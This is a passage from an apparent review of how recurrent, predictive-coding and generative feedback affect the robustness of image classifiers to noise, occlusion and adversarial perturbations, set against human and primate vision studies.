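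In a further test, a scrambled picture replaced each image after 34 to 267 milliseconds, to interrupt recurrent processing. This mask reduced accuracy more for challenge images than for control images at every duration up to 167 milliseconds, but not at 267. Delays and masking effects show that recognition takes longer for some images, but as Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, they don't prove that loops do the extra processing.

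In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) found related evidence in people. They compared artificial networks with magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Activity in the ventral stream changed substantially during the first 300 milliseconds, and distinctions between categories emerged in different areas one after another. Kietzmann and colleagues concluded that only recurrent models could capture these changes.

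Feedback may also correct mistakes that people would otherwise make. People can see a pair of dots, one black and one white, as tilted at right angles to its true direction, but normally only away from the centre of gaze. Zhaoping (2026), in *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, proposes that the brain uses feedback mainly in central vision, to check a first impression against details still available in V1. In the experiment, a mask replaced the dots after 10 to 100 milliseconds. When the dots were visible for 20 milliseconds or less, observers saw the illusion in central vision too. This result fits the idea that feedback overrules a false first impression, although it concerns the tilt of dots and not the identity of objects.

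This research supports recurrence more strongly as a remedy for clutter and hidden parts than for adversarial perturbations. The challenge images were visibly difficult, whereas an adversarial image looks almost identical to one that the network classifies correctly.

### Loops or more layers

A deeper feedforward network might do the same extra processing. Kar et al. found that networks with more than 20 layers failed on fewer challenge images than the eight-layer AlexNet. Both these deeper networks and a shallower network with loops also predicted the late IT responses better. IT took even longer to solve the images that the deeper networks still got wrong. Kar et al. therefore suggest that additional layers do some of the computation that the brain does with loops.

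This is consistent with the fact that a recurrent network can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward one. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte add that some modern feedforward networks may already resemble unrolled recurrent ones. They cite Liao and Poggio, who made the layers of a ResNet share weights, as the time steps of a recurrent network do. The resulting network performed about as well as an ordinary ResNet, with far fewer parameters.

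Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte nevertheless expect networks with loops to find better solutions to some problems, because vision often involves improving a guess. To trace a long outline, for example, a network with loops could learn one local rule about which edges belong together and apply it repeatedly, instead of learning a separate template for every possible shape. The clearest pairs of edges join first and help settle the doubtful ones. At every step, conflicting interpretations can weaken each other while compatible ones grow stronger.

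If an adversarial perturbation created a few misleading edges, information from the rest of the image might override them in this way. But an attacker can unroll the network too and compute the gradient through all its time steps, so loops do not automatically protect it.

In one experiment that van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe, a recurrent network stopped once its confidence reached a threshold, so it ran longer on hard images. With different thresholds, it roughly matched the accuracy of three feedforward networks that used the same amount of computation, so recurrence made the network more flexible but not more accurate.

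Occlusion, where one object partly hides another, should be a good test of the need for recurrence. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) concluded from brain recordings, behaviour and modelling that recurrent processing is essential for recognising partly hidden objects. Kang and colleagues tested this on artificial networks, using pictures in which one item of clothing hid 50% to 75% of another. They trained five copies of each of 23 network designs to name both items.

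Recurrent networks beat feedforward ones with the same number of layers. But a wide feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best recurrent network. That recurrent network had four recurrent layers, three of them convolutional, and ran for ten steps. Accuracy depended less on the number of parameters than on *computational depth*, the number of processing steps between the image and the answer, whether those steps came from layers or loops.

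However, only the recurrent networks used a method that Kang and colleagues call *explaining-away*. They first identified the item in front, then used the result to interpret what was missing from the item behind. An experiment with people gave results consistent with explaining-away, so loops may be needed to imitate how people see hidden objects, even if a deep network can name the objects without loops.

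Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, reached a similar conclusion with photographs. They compared 15 networks with 218 people at recognizing objects that were cluttered, partly hidden, partly deleted or scrambled. Larger networks were more accurate, and recurrence gave no clear advantage beyond the effect of size. Larger recurrent networks also matched the pattern of people's mistakes less well than smaller ones did. The feedforward networks did not show this trend.

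### Lateral and top-down connections

A recurrent unit combines the signal from the layer below with activity from the previous time step. Suppose a unit receives a steady input of 0.5 and adds half of its own previous activity, and the network then applies tanh, a function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The unit's activity is 0.46 at the first step, 0.62 at the second and 0.67 at the third, then settles near 0.69. If the input varies from step to step, the previous activity smooths out some of the variation. In a convolutional network, a small filter applies this update at every position, so each unit also receives the earlier activity of its neighbours.

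Spoerer and colleagues compared networks with different combinations of bottom-up (B), lateral (L) and top-down (T) connections. All had two hidden layers, and the recurrent ones ran for four time steps. Two larger feedforward networks served as controls for the extra parameters.

| Network | Connections | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| B | Bottom-up | 9,898 |
| B-K | Bottom-up, with larger filters | 26,794 |
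| B-F | Bottom-up, with more filters | 38,218 |
| BT | Bottom-up and top-down | 19,114 |
| BL | Bottom-up and lateral | 28,330 |
| BLT | All three | 37,546 |

In one task, fragments of other digits covered the digit the network had to name. In another, three to five digits overlapped and the network had to name them all. The recurrent networks did better than the feedforward controls at every level of occlusion, and when nothing covered the digit.

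The recurrent networks were also more accurate than the controls on handwritten digits with Gaussian noise as strong as the image signal or twice as strong. Spoerer and colleagues had expected no benefit here, because if a linear filter is the best detector for a fixed pattern, such as an edge, it remains the best when independent noise is added, leaving nothing for recurrence to improve. The prediction may have failed because real networks are not linear. But the recurrent networks also ran for four time steps and the controls for one, so greater computational depth could explain some of the advantage.

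The experiment does not settle whether lateral or top-down connections matter more. Both hidden layers can have lateral connections, but only the lower one can receive top-down signals from a layer above, so BL has 9,216 more parameters than BT. *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (Greco, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2025) describes Spoerer and colleagues' results for the two kinds of connection as mixed.

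Kietzmann and colleagues had also tried to separate the effects of lateral and top-down connections by "virtual cooling", silencing chosen connections in a trained network much as physiologists silence part of a brain by cooling it. Both kinds mattered, but lateral connections contributed more to accuracy and to the match with brain activity. This was unexpected because top-down connections are so common in the cortex.

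### Feedback with and without dropout

Greco and colleagues suspected that top-down feedback had shown little benefit because earlier networks lacked the variability of real neurons. They trained networks with and without feedback, and with and without dropout, which silences units at random during training. They trained ten networks for each of the four combinations, because networks of the same design can differ considerably depending on their random starting weights.

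Each network had three convolutional layers and ran for ten time steps on the same CIFAR-10 image. All had lateral connections, so even the networks that Greco and colleagues call "feedforward" contained loops. *Lateral-only* is a clearer name for them. At each step, a layer added its bottom-up and lateral inputs and applied tanh to the sum.

In the feedback networks, the lowest layer has two further operations. The network enlarges the top layer's activity from the previous step to the size of the lowest layer, places it alongside the bottom-up signal, and combines the two with another set of filters, V (the asterisk means applying them):

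activity of layer 1 at step t = tanh(V \* [bottom-up signal, enlarged activity of layer 3 at step t − 1])

Training adjusts V along with all the other weights, so the network learns how to use the feedback. The network gives an answer at each of ten steps, and the loss is the sum of their errors, which rewards the network for being right early.

The feedback networks had 1,590,602 parameters. The lateral-only networks had more filters per layer, which brought their total to 1,570,522. This rules out parameter count as an explanation, but signals in the feedback networks still passed through additional layers at each step.

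All four kinds of network classified about 70% of clean images correctly, and the lateral-only ones did slightly better than those with feedback. Greco and colleagues then tested them on noise and on adversarial perturbations, neither of which had appeared in training.

| Training | Gaussian noise | FGSM perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | Feedback did worse than lateral-only | Feedback did better at high ε |
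| With dropout | Feedback did best of all | Feedback did best of all as ε increased |

The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and affected between 5% and 95% of the pixels. Without dropout, the feedback networks reached a lower peak accuracy than the lateral-only ones as the noise increased and lost accuracy sooner over the ten steps. With dropout, this order reversed. Extra layers alone cannot explain the improvement, since the feedback networks without dropout had them too.

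However, the noise changed at every time step, so each network saw ten different noisy copies of the same image. Averaging ten independent copies reduces noise to about a third, and a network with loops may learn to do something similar. Both kinds of network could use their lateral loops for this, so the comparison is fair. But the test is more like recognising an object in a noisy video, whereas ImageNet-C requires recognising it in a single noisy photograph.

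Greco and colleagues used FGSM for the adversarial test, with ε from 0.01 to 0.05, or about 3/255 to 13/255. Feedback helped at high ε even without dropout, which does not fit their general conclusion that feedback alone provides no robustness. The differences were fairly small, though, and at the largest ε all four kinds of network had roughly 34% to 40% accuracy.

This was a transfer attack that used FGSM, a one-step method, to compute the perturbations on a separate two-layer network. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the tested network would respond to an attack that follows the gradient through its own loops.

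The journal *Patterns* published the work in October 2026. In the press release, idw's *Brain research* (2026), Greco says the team had assumed feedback alone would be enough. The networks were small and, by current standards, inaccurate on clean images, so it is unclear whether the same combination would help a large modern classifier.

### How feedback might steady the network

Greco and colleagues think that dropout and feedback help in different ways. Dropout prevents units from relying too much on particular other units, because any of them may be switched off, but it spreads the activity over more dimensions. Feedback then uses the network's current estimate of the object to restrict the activity in the lowest layer to fewer dimensions, so noise that pushes the activity in other directions would have less effect.

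To measure the number of dimensions, they recorded the lowest layer's responses to many images. For each response, they found the two most similar responses and divided the distance to the second by the distance to the first. This ratio is above 2 for about half the points in one-dimensional data, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten-dimensional data, because the two nearest neighbours there tend to be almost equally far away. The distribution of the ratios therefore gives an estimate of the dimension.

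Lateral-only networks with dropout had the highest dimension, and adding feedback reduced it considerably. In the feedback networks trained with dropout, the combined signal also had a lower dimension than the bottom-up signal for clean, noisy and adversarial images. The distances between categories in the combined signal resembled those in the top-down signal more than those in the bottom-up signal, so the feedback had a strong influence.

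The results for noisy images complicate this explanation. Feedback also reduced the dimension in networks trained without dropout, but those networks were less accurate than the lateral-only ones. Dropout made feedback useful, but the combined signal had a higher dimension with dropout than without it. Fewer dimensions are therefore not enough to make a network robust, and the information about the object that feedback carries probably matters too. Greco and colleagues did not train the feedback to reconstruct the image or predict activity in lower layers, unlike the feedback in some generative models.

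### Feedback that fades over time

Calhas and Oliveira (2025), in *Deep Feedback Models*, feed the output of a whole deep network back to its input. A long loop like this can become unstable, because small changes may grow each time they go round. To prevent this, each pass adds less than the one before:

state after T steps = starting state + sum over t from 0 to T − 1 of (network's output at step t × e^(−t/τ))

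Here τ controls how quickly the contributions fade. The experiments use τ = 1 and five steps, which gives weights of 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02. The first pass has about 64% of the total weight, and later passes mostly make small corrections.

One study compared a ResNet-18 with feedback to an ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with different levels of Gaussian noise added.

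| Network | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at the highest noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 36.31% | 26.04% |
| With feedback | 41.83% | 27.80% |

Calhas and Oliveira describe the feedback network as more robust because it was more accurate at every noise level. But its lead shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 1.8 as noise increased, and it lost a third of its accuracy while the feedforward network lost 28%. Feedback made the network better at classifying images in general, but noise harmed it more. The relative version of mCE is meant to detect this problem.

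The networks also trained on images with added noise, so the experiment does not test how they perform on a kind of damage absent from training. The feedback network processed each image five times, and without a deeper feedforward network for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from extra computation.

### A network wired like the fly's visual system

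All these networks copy only the general idea of a loop. In November 2026, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, tested a network that follows the wiring of an animal. FlyNet has 45,669 model neurons and 1.51 million connections, based on a map of the fruit fly's visual system. The wiring leaves only 734 parameters to train. FlyNet is a limited test of recurrence because this part of the fly's brain is mostly feedforward.

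FlyNet had to judge whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. It remained accurate under flicker, noise, jitter and fog, but its accuracy collapsed when PGD altered the pattern on the object's surface. An attack that estimated the gradient by trial and error, without access to the weights, also succeeded.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared FlyNet with two recurrent networks that lacked its detailed wiring, one with about five times as many connections and one with the same number. Both were more robust than FlyNet under almost every kind of disturbance, including all the adversarial attacks. The copied wiring seems to save computation without adding robustness. However, they trained each design only once, and the network with the same number of connections had far more trainable parameters.

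FlyNet probably resists video corruptions because its memory of earlier frames smooths out brief changes. A feedforward network also handled every video corruption better when it received five or ten frames at once instead of two, so a network can benefit from past frames without recurrent connections.

Repeated processing of the same images had less consistent effects. RAFT, a network that estimates motion by refining its answer over several rounds, resisted PGD attacks much better with twelve rounds than with six. But the extra rounds did not help against transfer attacks or the attack that estimated gradients, and they made RAFT worse in fog and jitter. They may therefore have made the gradient harder to follow without making the network more robust. The extra rounds also had little consistent effect when RAFT received the same coarse images as FlyNet.

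Garcia-Duran and colleagues also found how the attack fooled FlyNet. Flies detect motion by comparing the brightness at neighbouring points after a short delay. The adversarial patterns reversed the result of this comparison, so an approaching object seemed to recede. When the researchers designed a pattern to reverse the comparison without using FlyNet, the network's average estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. An illusion called *reverse-phi*, in which a moving pattern repeatedly swaps light and dark, reverses the same comparison. Real flies turn the wrong way when they see it, so FlyNet may have inherited this weakness from the fly.

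## The view that a generative model is missing

Greco and colleagues let training decide what information their feedback carried. Other researchers use feedback to predict what the image should look like if the network's current answer is right. This requires a *generative model*, which can produce or score images or features as well as label them. An ordinary classifier makes no such prediction, so it cannot check its answer against the image this way. When a perturbation made "ostrich" AlexNet's highest-scoring label, no part of the network compared the photograph with a prediction of what an ostrich looks like.

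### Checking an answer against the image

Bayes' rule shows how a generative model can classify. Up to a constant that is the same for every label:

probability of the label, given the image = probability of the image, given the label × probability of the label

An ordinary network learns the left-hand side directly. A generative classifier learns how likely each image is within each category and uses that to work out the label. Suppose a model gives an image a likelihood of 0.02 as a cat and 0.005 as a dog. If cats and dogs are equally common, the probability of "cat" is 0.02 ÷ 0.025, or 80%. If both likelihoods were a thousand times smaller, the probability would still be 80%, but we could tell from the low likelihoods that the image looks like neither animal. We can't tell this from softmax outputs, because they always add up to 1.

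Learning to reconstruct images may also discourage a network from using the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. If a reconstruction omits a faint pattern of 8/255 per pixel, its squared error rises by only about 0.001 at each pixel, so the model gains little from learning the pattern. But a classifier can base its whole answer on that pattern if the pattern helps predict the label.

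Some everyday experiences suggest that people have a generative model. In *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition*, Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky (2024) point out that people can picture absent objects, see partly hidden ones as complete, and find faces in tea stains. They acknowledge that direct experimental evidence for generative processes in the brain is still limited.

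### Predictive coding

*Predictive coding* is the theory that higher brain areas predict the activity of lower ones and use the prediction errors to correct themselves. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed an influential model of it in 1999. In their model, the activity of each layer is an estimate of what caused the input, such as an edge or a shape. Top-down connections turn this estimate into a prediction for the layer below, and bottom-up connections send back only what the prediction missed. The estimate then changes according to:

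change in activity = a × (error in predicting the layer below, carried up through the weights) + b × (prediction from the layer above − current activity)

The term with *a* makes the estimate fit the input better, and the term with *b* moves it closer to the prediction from the layer above. The layers repeat this update until the errors stop shrinking.

The theory can explain why certain neurons in V1 respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one that extends beyond their patch of the visual field. Edges in natural scenes usually continue, so a higher area can predict the long bar well, which leaves little error for the neuron to signal. A short bar is harder to predict and produces a larger error.

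### How Predify works

In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added predictive feedback to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two networks already trained to classify ImageNet images. They divided VGG16 into five blocks of layers and EfficientNetB0 into eight. They gave each block new feedback filters that predict the activity of the block below or, for the lowest block, the image itself. They trained these filters on clean images, without labels, to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual activity. The original weights stayed fixed, so the first pass through the network gives the same answer as the original network.

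After the first pass, each block repeatedly updates its activity:

new activity = β × feedforward drive + λ × prediction from above + (1 − β − λ) × old activity − α × error gradient

The feedforward drive is what the original weights compute from the block below. The feedback is the prediction from above. The old activity acts as a memory that slows changes. The error gradient corrects a block's activity when the block wrongly predicts the one below. For example, a unit with activity 1.3 might predict that a lower unit's activity is twice its own, or 2.6. If the actual value is 3, the squared error is 0.16 and its gradient is −1.6. With α = 0.01, the correction raises the unit's activity by 0.016, which brings the prediction closer to 3.

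Choksi and colleagues began with β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01 for every block. To see how strongly the feedback acts at these values, take one unit with a constant feedforward drive of 1.3 and a constant prediction of 1.0, and ignore the error gradient. The first pass sets the activity to 1.3. The next two updates give:

0.8 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1.27

0.8 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.27 = 1.267

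The activity then settles near 1.267. If the correct value was 1.0 and noise had added 0.3, the feedback would remove only about a ninth of the noise, however many steps the network ran. With β and λ both at 0.3, the defaults in the group's software, the activity would settle at 1.15 and the feedback would remove half the noise. In a full network, the predictions also change at each step, because the higher blocks receive corrected activity from below. But these predictions are still based on the same noisy image, so they may also be wrong.

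The feedforward drive is the main difference from Rao and Ballard's model, in which only errors travel upwards. Choksi and colleagues found that the drive made training more stable. It also addresses a common criticism of predictive coding, that it does not explain why ordinary feedforward activity dominates error signals in the brain. However, a network with β = 0.8 is still mostly feedforward, so it tests only a mild version of the theory. Setting β to zero would restore the original version.

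### Predify on noise and other corruptions

The effect on accuracy was also modest. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet validation images with added Gaussian noise that each network classified correctly on the first pass and after 15 updates.

| Noise level (σ) | VGG16, first pass | VGG16, 15 updates | EfficientNetB0, first pass | EfficientNetB0, 15 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
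| 0.5 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 57.7% | 56.2% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 1.0 | 5.6% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 23.6% |

VGG16 gained 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy at every noise level. EfficientNetB0 gained more in heavy noise but lost accuracy on clean images and in moderate noise.

Choksi and colleagues explain the gains by saying that the representations of noisy images gradually move towards those of clean ones. They compared the activity each noisy image produced with the activity from its clean version, and the two became more alike with every update, in every block of both networks. The feedback had never learned from noisy images, so the noise removal came from the updates themselves.

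The reconstructed pictures improved less. At the highest noise level in the table, the average squared difference between VGG16's reconstruction and the clean image fell by 6%. For EfficientNetB0 it fell by less than 1%, even though this network gained the most accuracy. The improvement in classification therefore probably comes more from cleaner activity in the higher blocks than from a cleaner picture.

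On ImageNet-C, the preset values reduced errors for Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise but did not improve the mCE, which here covered all 19 corruption types. Choksi and colleagues then tuned β and λ on images with Gaussian noise, after which the mCE of both networks improved over successive updates. Gaussian noise is one of the test's main corruptions, but the gains extended to types not used in the tuning. The updates also improved the mCE of a version of EfficientNetB0 that already resisted corruptions well.

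Predictive feedback was more difficult to apply to ResNets. It always helped when the researchers could choose separate values for each type of noise, but a single set of values that worked for all types was hard to find. This is a serious limitation when the type of noise in an image is not known in advance.

Predify also made targeted attacks slightly less successful, but Choksi and colleagues say the networks remain far from the best defences. The paper's attack tests have weaknesses too.

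Wen and colleagues had trained the feedback in an earlier predictive coding network only for classification. When Choksi and colleagues reran the code, accuracy stayed near chance until the last few steps, and the total reconstruction error grew over time instead of shrinking. The published feedforward baseline reached about 60% accuracy, but better training settings raised it to 70%, and a small design change raised it to 72%, matching the network with feedback. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from comparing it with a poorly trained baseline.

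### Stronger feedback in heavier noise

Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, asked how much feedback a network needs. They trained the ordinary weights and the predictive feedback on clean images and froze both. They then showed the network noisy images and let an optimisation program adjust only the strengths of the terms in the update. The program could reduce the feedback strength to zero if feedback were useless.

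Instead, the best feedback strength increased with the noise in a small three-layer network, in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories) and in EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet. In the two deeper networks, the feedback was strongest in the lower blocks and close to zero in the highest ones. This makes sense for a top-down signal, because noise hides local detail that the rest of the image may help to restore.

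The benefit depended on how freely the program could adjust these values. When all the blocks of ResNet-18 shared the same values, the improvement was consistent but marginal. With separate values for each block, accuracy in the heaviest noise rose by about 6%. For EfficientNetB0, accuracy rose by more than 20% in the heaviest Gaussian noise and more than 15% in the heaviest salt-and-pepper noise.

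Those gains are best-case figures because Alamia and colleagues ran the optimisation separately for each type and level of noise, which effectively gave the network advance information about the damage. In the three-layer experiments, the feedback network also beat feedforward networks with larger filters, more features or more layers, but the feedforward networks learned only from clean images and had no settings tuned on noise. The experiment is better evidence that feedback becomes more useful as noise increases than that feedback makes a network robust to unexpected damage. A brain would need some way to adjust its feedback to each image, and they suggest that attention might do this.

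The same study gives some support for training feedback to predict activity in lower layers. Feedback trained to reconstruct this activity made the three-layer network more accurate in noise than feedback trained to improve classification. Removing the top-down term lowered accuracy in heavy noise.

Adversarial attacks needed larger perturbations to fool networks with strong top-down feedback, but adding bottom-up error correction slightly reduced this benefit. A feedforward network with error correction alone was about as easy to fool as one without it. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the prediction errors emphasise the perturbation because it is the part of the image that the feedback fails to predict. Bottom-up prediction errors are central to Rao and Ballard's model, so these results are a problem for the claim that predictive coding protects people from adversarial perturbations.

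Brain recordings provide separate evidence that predictive feedback resembles human vision. In *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2026) compared VGG16, with and without Predify, to electrical recordings from the scalps of 34 people. The pictures came from the collection Kar et al. had used and included 121 challenge images and 121 control images. The feedback version predicted the recordings better in its first three blocks, and extra updates helped most with challenge images, between 200 and 220 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The effects were moderate, and the two highest blocks matched the brain no better, or even worse. These results also used much stronger feedback than Choksi and colleagues' preset (λ = 0.5 rather than 0.1), so they do not show that Predify's gains on noisy images came from becoming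 more like the brain.

### Self-consistency in CNN-F

Predify adds feedback to a classifier that is already trained. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) instead trains the classifier and the feedback together, in a design called CNN-F (convolutional neural network with feedback). Its generative model describes the label y, the features h that the early layers extract from the image, and hidden (*latent*) variables z. The latent variables are switches that record details the label leaves out, such as where in a small block the strongest response was. The label "shirt" does not specify the position of a sleeve, so the model needs the latent variables to produce the features of a particular shirt.

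The network looks for values that are *self-consistent*, meaning that each is the most probable one given the other two:

- ŷ = the label that maximises p(y | ĥ, ẑ)
- ĥ = the features that maximise p(h | ŷ, ẑ)
- ẑ = the switches that maximise p(z | ĥ, ŷ)

The first pass should nearly satisfy all three conditions when the image is easy. If the image is perturbed, the label may not match the features, and the network needs more passes to resolve the mismatch.

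Feedback changes how rectification and pooling work in CNN-F. Let f be a unit's feedforward value and g the value that the feedback predicts for it. An ordinary network replaces a negative f with zero. CNN-F does the same when g is zero or positive, but when g is negative it reverses the sign of f before rectifying, so a value of −0.6 would become 0 if g were positive and 0.6 if g were negative. Pooling picks the largest value in a block when g is zero or positive, and the smallest when g is negative. From −0.6, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, it would pick 0.3 in the first case and −0.6 in the second. CNN-F can therefore use a strong negative response as evidence when the feedback predicts a negative value, whereas an ordinary network would discard it.

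Huang and colleagues proved that a convolutional network using these operations has the same form as Bayesian inference in their generative model. The proof assumes that all labels are equally common, that the generated features always have the same overall size, and that a normalising sum is the same for every category. The network can then use the same weights to classify features on the way up and generate them on the way down.

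The whole loop has five steps:

1. The early layers turn the image into features, and an ordinary forward pass produces the first label scores and switches.
2. The feedback path generates features from those scores and switches.
3. The network moves its current features part of the way towards the generated ones.
4. A new forward pass, with the sign-dependent operations, produces new scores and switches.
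5. The network returns to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

On CIFAR-10, step 3 moved a feature a tenth of the way to its generated value. A feature of 1.3 with a generated value of 1.0 would move to 1.27, the same as in the first Predify update. If the generated value stayed the same, the next round would take the feature to 1.243 and further rounds would eventually take it to 1.0, though the CIFAR-10 version ran for only two rounds. Predify's unit stops near 1.267 because the original input keeps pulling it back. CNN-F can therefore correct a larger error, but it can also drift further from the image if its first answer was wrong.

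On Fashion-MNIST, CNN-F resisted FGSM and PGD better than an ordinary network even without adversarial training, and training with more rounds made it more resistant. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues combined the feedback with adversarial training and compared the resulting network with an adversarially trained one without feedback, at a budget of 8/255. They tried several attacks and reported each network's lowest accuracy.

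| Network | Clean images | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 79.1% | 42.3% |
| CNN-F, answer from the last round | 78.7% | 48.9% |
| CNN-F, average of all rounds | 80.3% | 48.7% |

A gain of 6.6 points on top of adversarial training is substantial. However, the strongest gradient attack on CNN-F targeted only the first pass, before any feedback, which may be a sign of gradient masking. It is also unclear what caused the gain. CNN-F was trained with extra losses, one of which rewarded the network for generating the clean image's features from the perturbed image. This could improve robustness whether or not the network later used its feedback. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether similar losses would also help a feedforward network. Reviewers also wanted comparisons with other robust networks and tests on larger images.

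### Feedback that learns with the classifier

In ordinary training, backpropagation already provides a backward path that carries errors from the output down to the lower layers. That path copies the forward weights and has no role once training ends. In *Brain-like Flexible Visual Inference by Harnessing Feedback-Feedforward Alignment*, Toosi and Issa (2023) also used it as a generative model.

In this method, one path learns to turn an image into ten label scores, and a separate path learns to turn those scores back into the image. Errors in the label travel down the generating path to adjust the classifier, and errors in the reconstruction travel up the classifying path to adjust the generator. The paths gradually become approximate inverses of each other, although no rule forces their weights to match. The lack of such a rule also makes the method somewhat more biologically plausible,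 since the brain has no known way to copy the strengths of its forward connections into its backward ones.

On handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained this way classified slightly less accurately than one trained with backpropagation, but reconstructed the digits about as well as a network trained only for reconstruction. Although it was trained only on clean images, it was more accurate than the backpropagation network on noisy digits and more resistant to white-box attacks.

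The generative path may not explain the robustness, some of which probably comes from avoiding backpropagation. Toosi and Issa also tested feedback alignment, an older method that sends errors back through fixed random weights and cannot produce a useful reconstruction. Networks trained with it also resisted noise and attacks better than the backpropagation network.

Toosi and Issa then connected the paths in a loop, so that each reconstruction became the next input. For noisy digits, the loop produced cleaner pictures and kept classification accuracy steady. When they covered part of a digit with a black square of 15 by 15 pixels, more than a quarter of the picture, the loop filled the gap with plausible strokes. However, their method lagged behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10, so they ran the loop experiments only on digits.

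### Reconstruction as a guide to attention

A network can also use a reconstruction to select which parts of an image to ignore. Ahn and colleagues built ORA (Object Reconstruction-guided Attention) to do this. It represents each category with a group of units instead of a single score, so the group for "3" can also record how thick or slanted the digit is. A decoder turns the most active group into a picture of the object. ORA converts this picture into a mask, blocks everything outside the mask, and classifies the image again. It stops when its confidence is high enough or after five passes. Within each pass, it also weakens links between features and categories if those links lead to poor reconstructions.

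The researchers trained ORA and ordinary networks on clean digits and tested them on MNIST-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to MNIST. They used two kinds of encoder, the part of a network that extracts features.

| Network | Two-layer encoder | ResNet-18 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 88.9% | 81.9% |
| ORA | 88.3% | 91.8% |

ORA was almost 10 points better than the feedforward network with the deeper encoder, but slightly worse with the small one. Ahn and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, which harmed the deep feedforward network but not ORA. The 2.9-point gap between the best version of each may therefore be the fairest measure of ORA's benefit.

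How the network uses its reconstruction seems to be crucial. A capsule network, which learns to reconstruct digits but does not use the result as feedback, scored only 75.1%. Removing ORA's mask lowered its accuracy by more than 6 points. Removing the adjustment of the feature links had no clear effect on accuracy with the deeper encoder, but the network took more passes to reach an answer.

Ahn and colleagues also tested ORA on ImageNet-C with 16 broad categories. On average it was more than 7 points more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 at the higher levels of corruption, and up to 35 points more accurate under Gaussian noise. It gave little or no benefit for some kinds of blur and did worse on pixelated images. The group could train each network only once. They used a separate segmentation model to outline the objects in ORA's training images, so that ORA would reconstruct the objects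 without the background. The ResNet-50 had no such outlines, and learning where objects end may account for part of ORA's advantage.

Experiments with people gave ORA some support as a model of human vision. In one, 146 people identified corrupted digits. They took 985 milliseconds on average for digits that ORA recognised in one pass, 1,170 for those that needed two or three, and 1,265 for those that needed four or five. The correlation between the number of passes and response time was weaker for individual digits, at 0.33. In another experiment, 184 people judged which of two wrong answers a person would be more likely to give, and tended to choose ORA's over the feedforward network's.

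The same errors show that checking an image against a guess can make a wrong guess look more convincing, because the generative model can fill in evidence for it. ORA sometimes joined specks of noise into a line and reconstructed a 4 as a 9, or treated a zigzag of noise as part of a 1 and identified it as a 7.

### Analysis by synthesis

ORA, CNN-F and Predify all start from a feedforward guess, so a perturbation that changes the guess can mislead the feedback. *Analysis by synthesis* avoids this by testing every category. In 2018, Lukas Schott and colleagues used it to build an MNIST classifier with a separate generative model for each of the ten digits. Given a new image, the classifier searches within each model for the picture that best explains the image. It then chooses the digit whose model gives the best explanation, allowing for how unusual that version of the digit would be.

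A simplified calculation shows why this should resist small perturbations. Suppose the program compares only L2 distances. Let d₇ be the distance from the image to the nearest picture that the "7" model can produce, and d₁ the distance to the nearest one from the "1" model. A perturbation of size δ can change each distance by at most δ, so turning a 7 into a 1 requires:

δ ≥ (d₁ − d₇) ÷ 2

If the distances are 5 and 2, the perturbation's size must be at least 1.5. Unlike an ordinary network, this classifier cannot amplify a faint pattern.

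Schott and colleagues tested their generative classifier against many kinds of attack, including one they designed for it. The classifier performed well under several measures of perturbation size, while the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted L∞ changes but was easy to fool with other kinds. Most of the perturbations that fooled the generative classifier also made the digit look ambiguous to people. A robust classifier should behave this way, since a person might reasonably change their answer too.

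The same calculation shows why photographs are harder. Digits are simple shapes on an empty background, so a model of 7s can reproduce a particular 7 closely. A model of dogs would also have to reproduce the fur, the grass and the lighting in a particular photograph. If the nearest "dog" picture is at a distance of 40 and the nearest "cat" picture is at 40.3, the guarantee covers only perturbations smaller than 0.15, well below RobustBench's L2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Better generative models would help by reducing the errors unrelated to the category.

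### Classifiers built from diffusion models

Diffusion models can generate realistic photographs, so they are a natural choice for extending analysis by synthesis beyond digits. Such a model learns to predict the random noise added to training images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Many diffusion models also use a text description when predicting the noise.

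A diffusion classifier uses these predictions to compare labels. It adds known noise to the image and asks the model to predict that noise under each description, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". For each label c, it computes:

error(c) = average over many noisy copies of ‖actual noise − noise predicted with label c‖²

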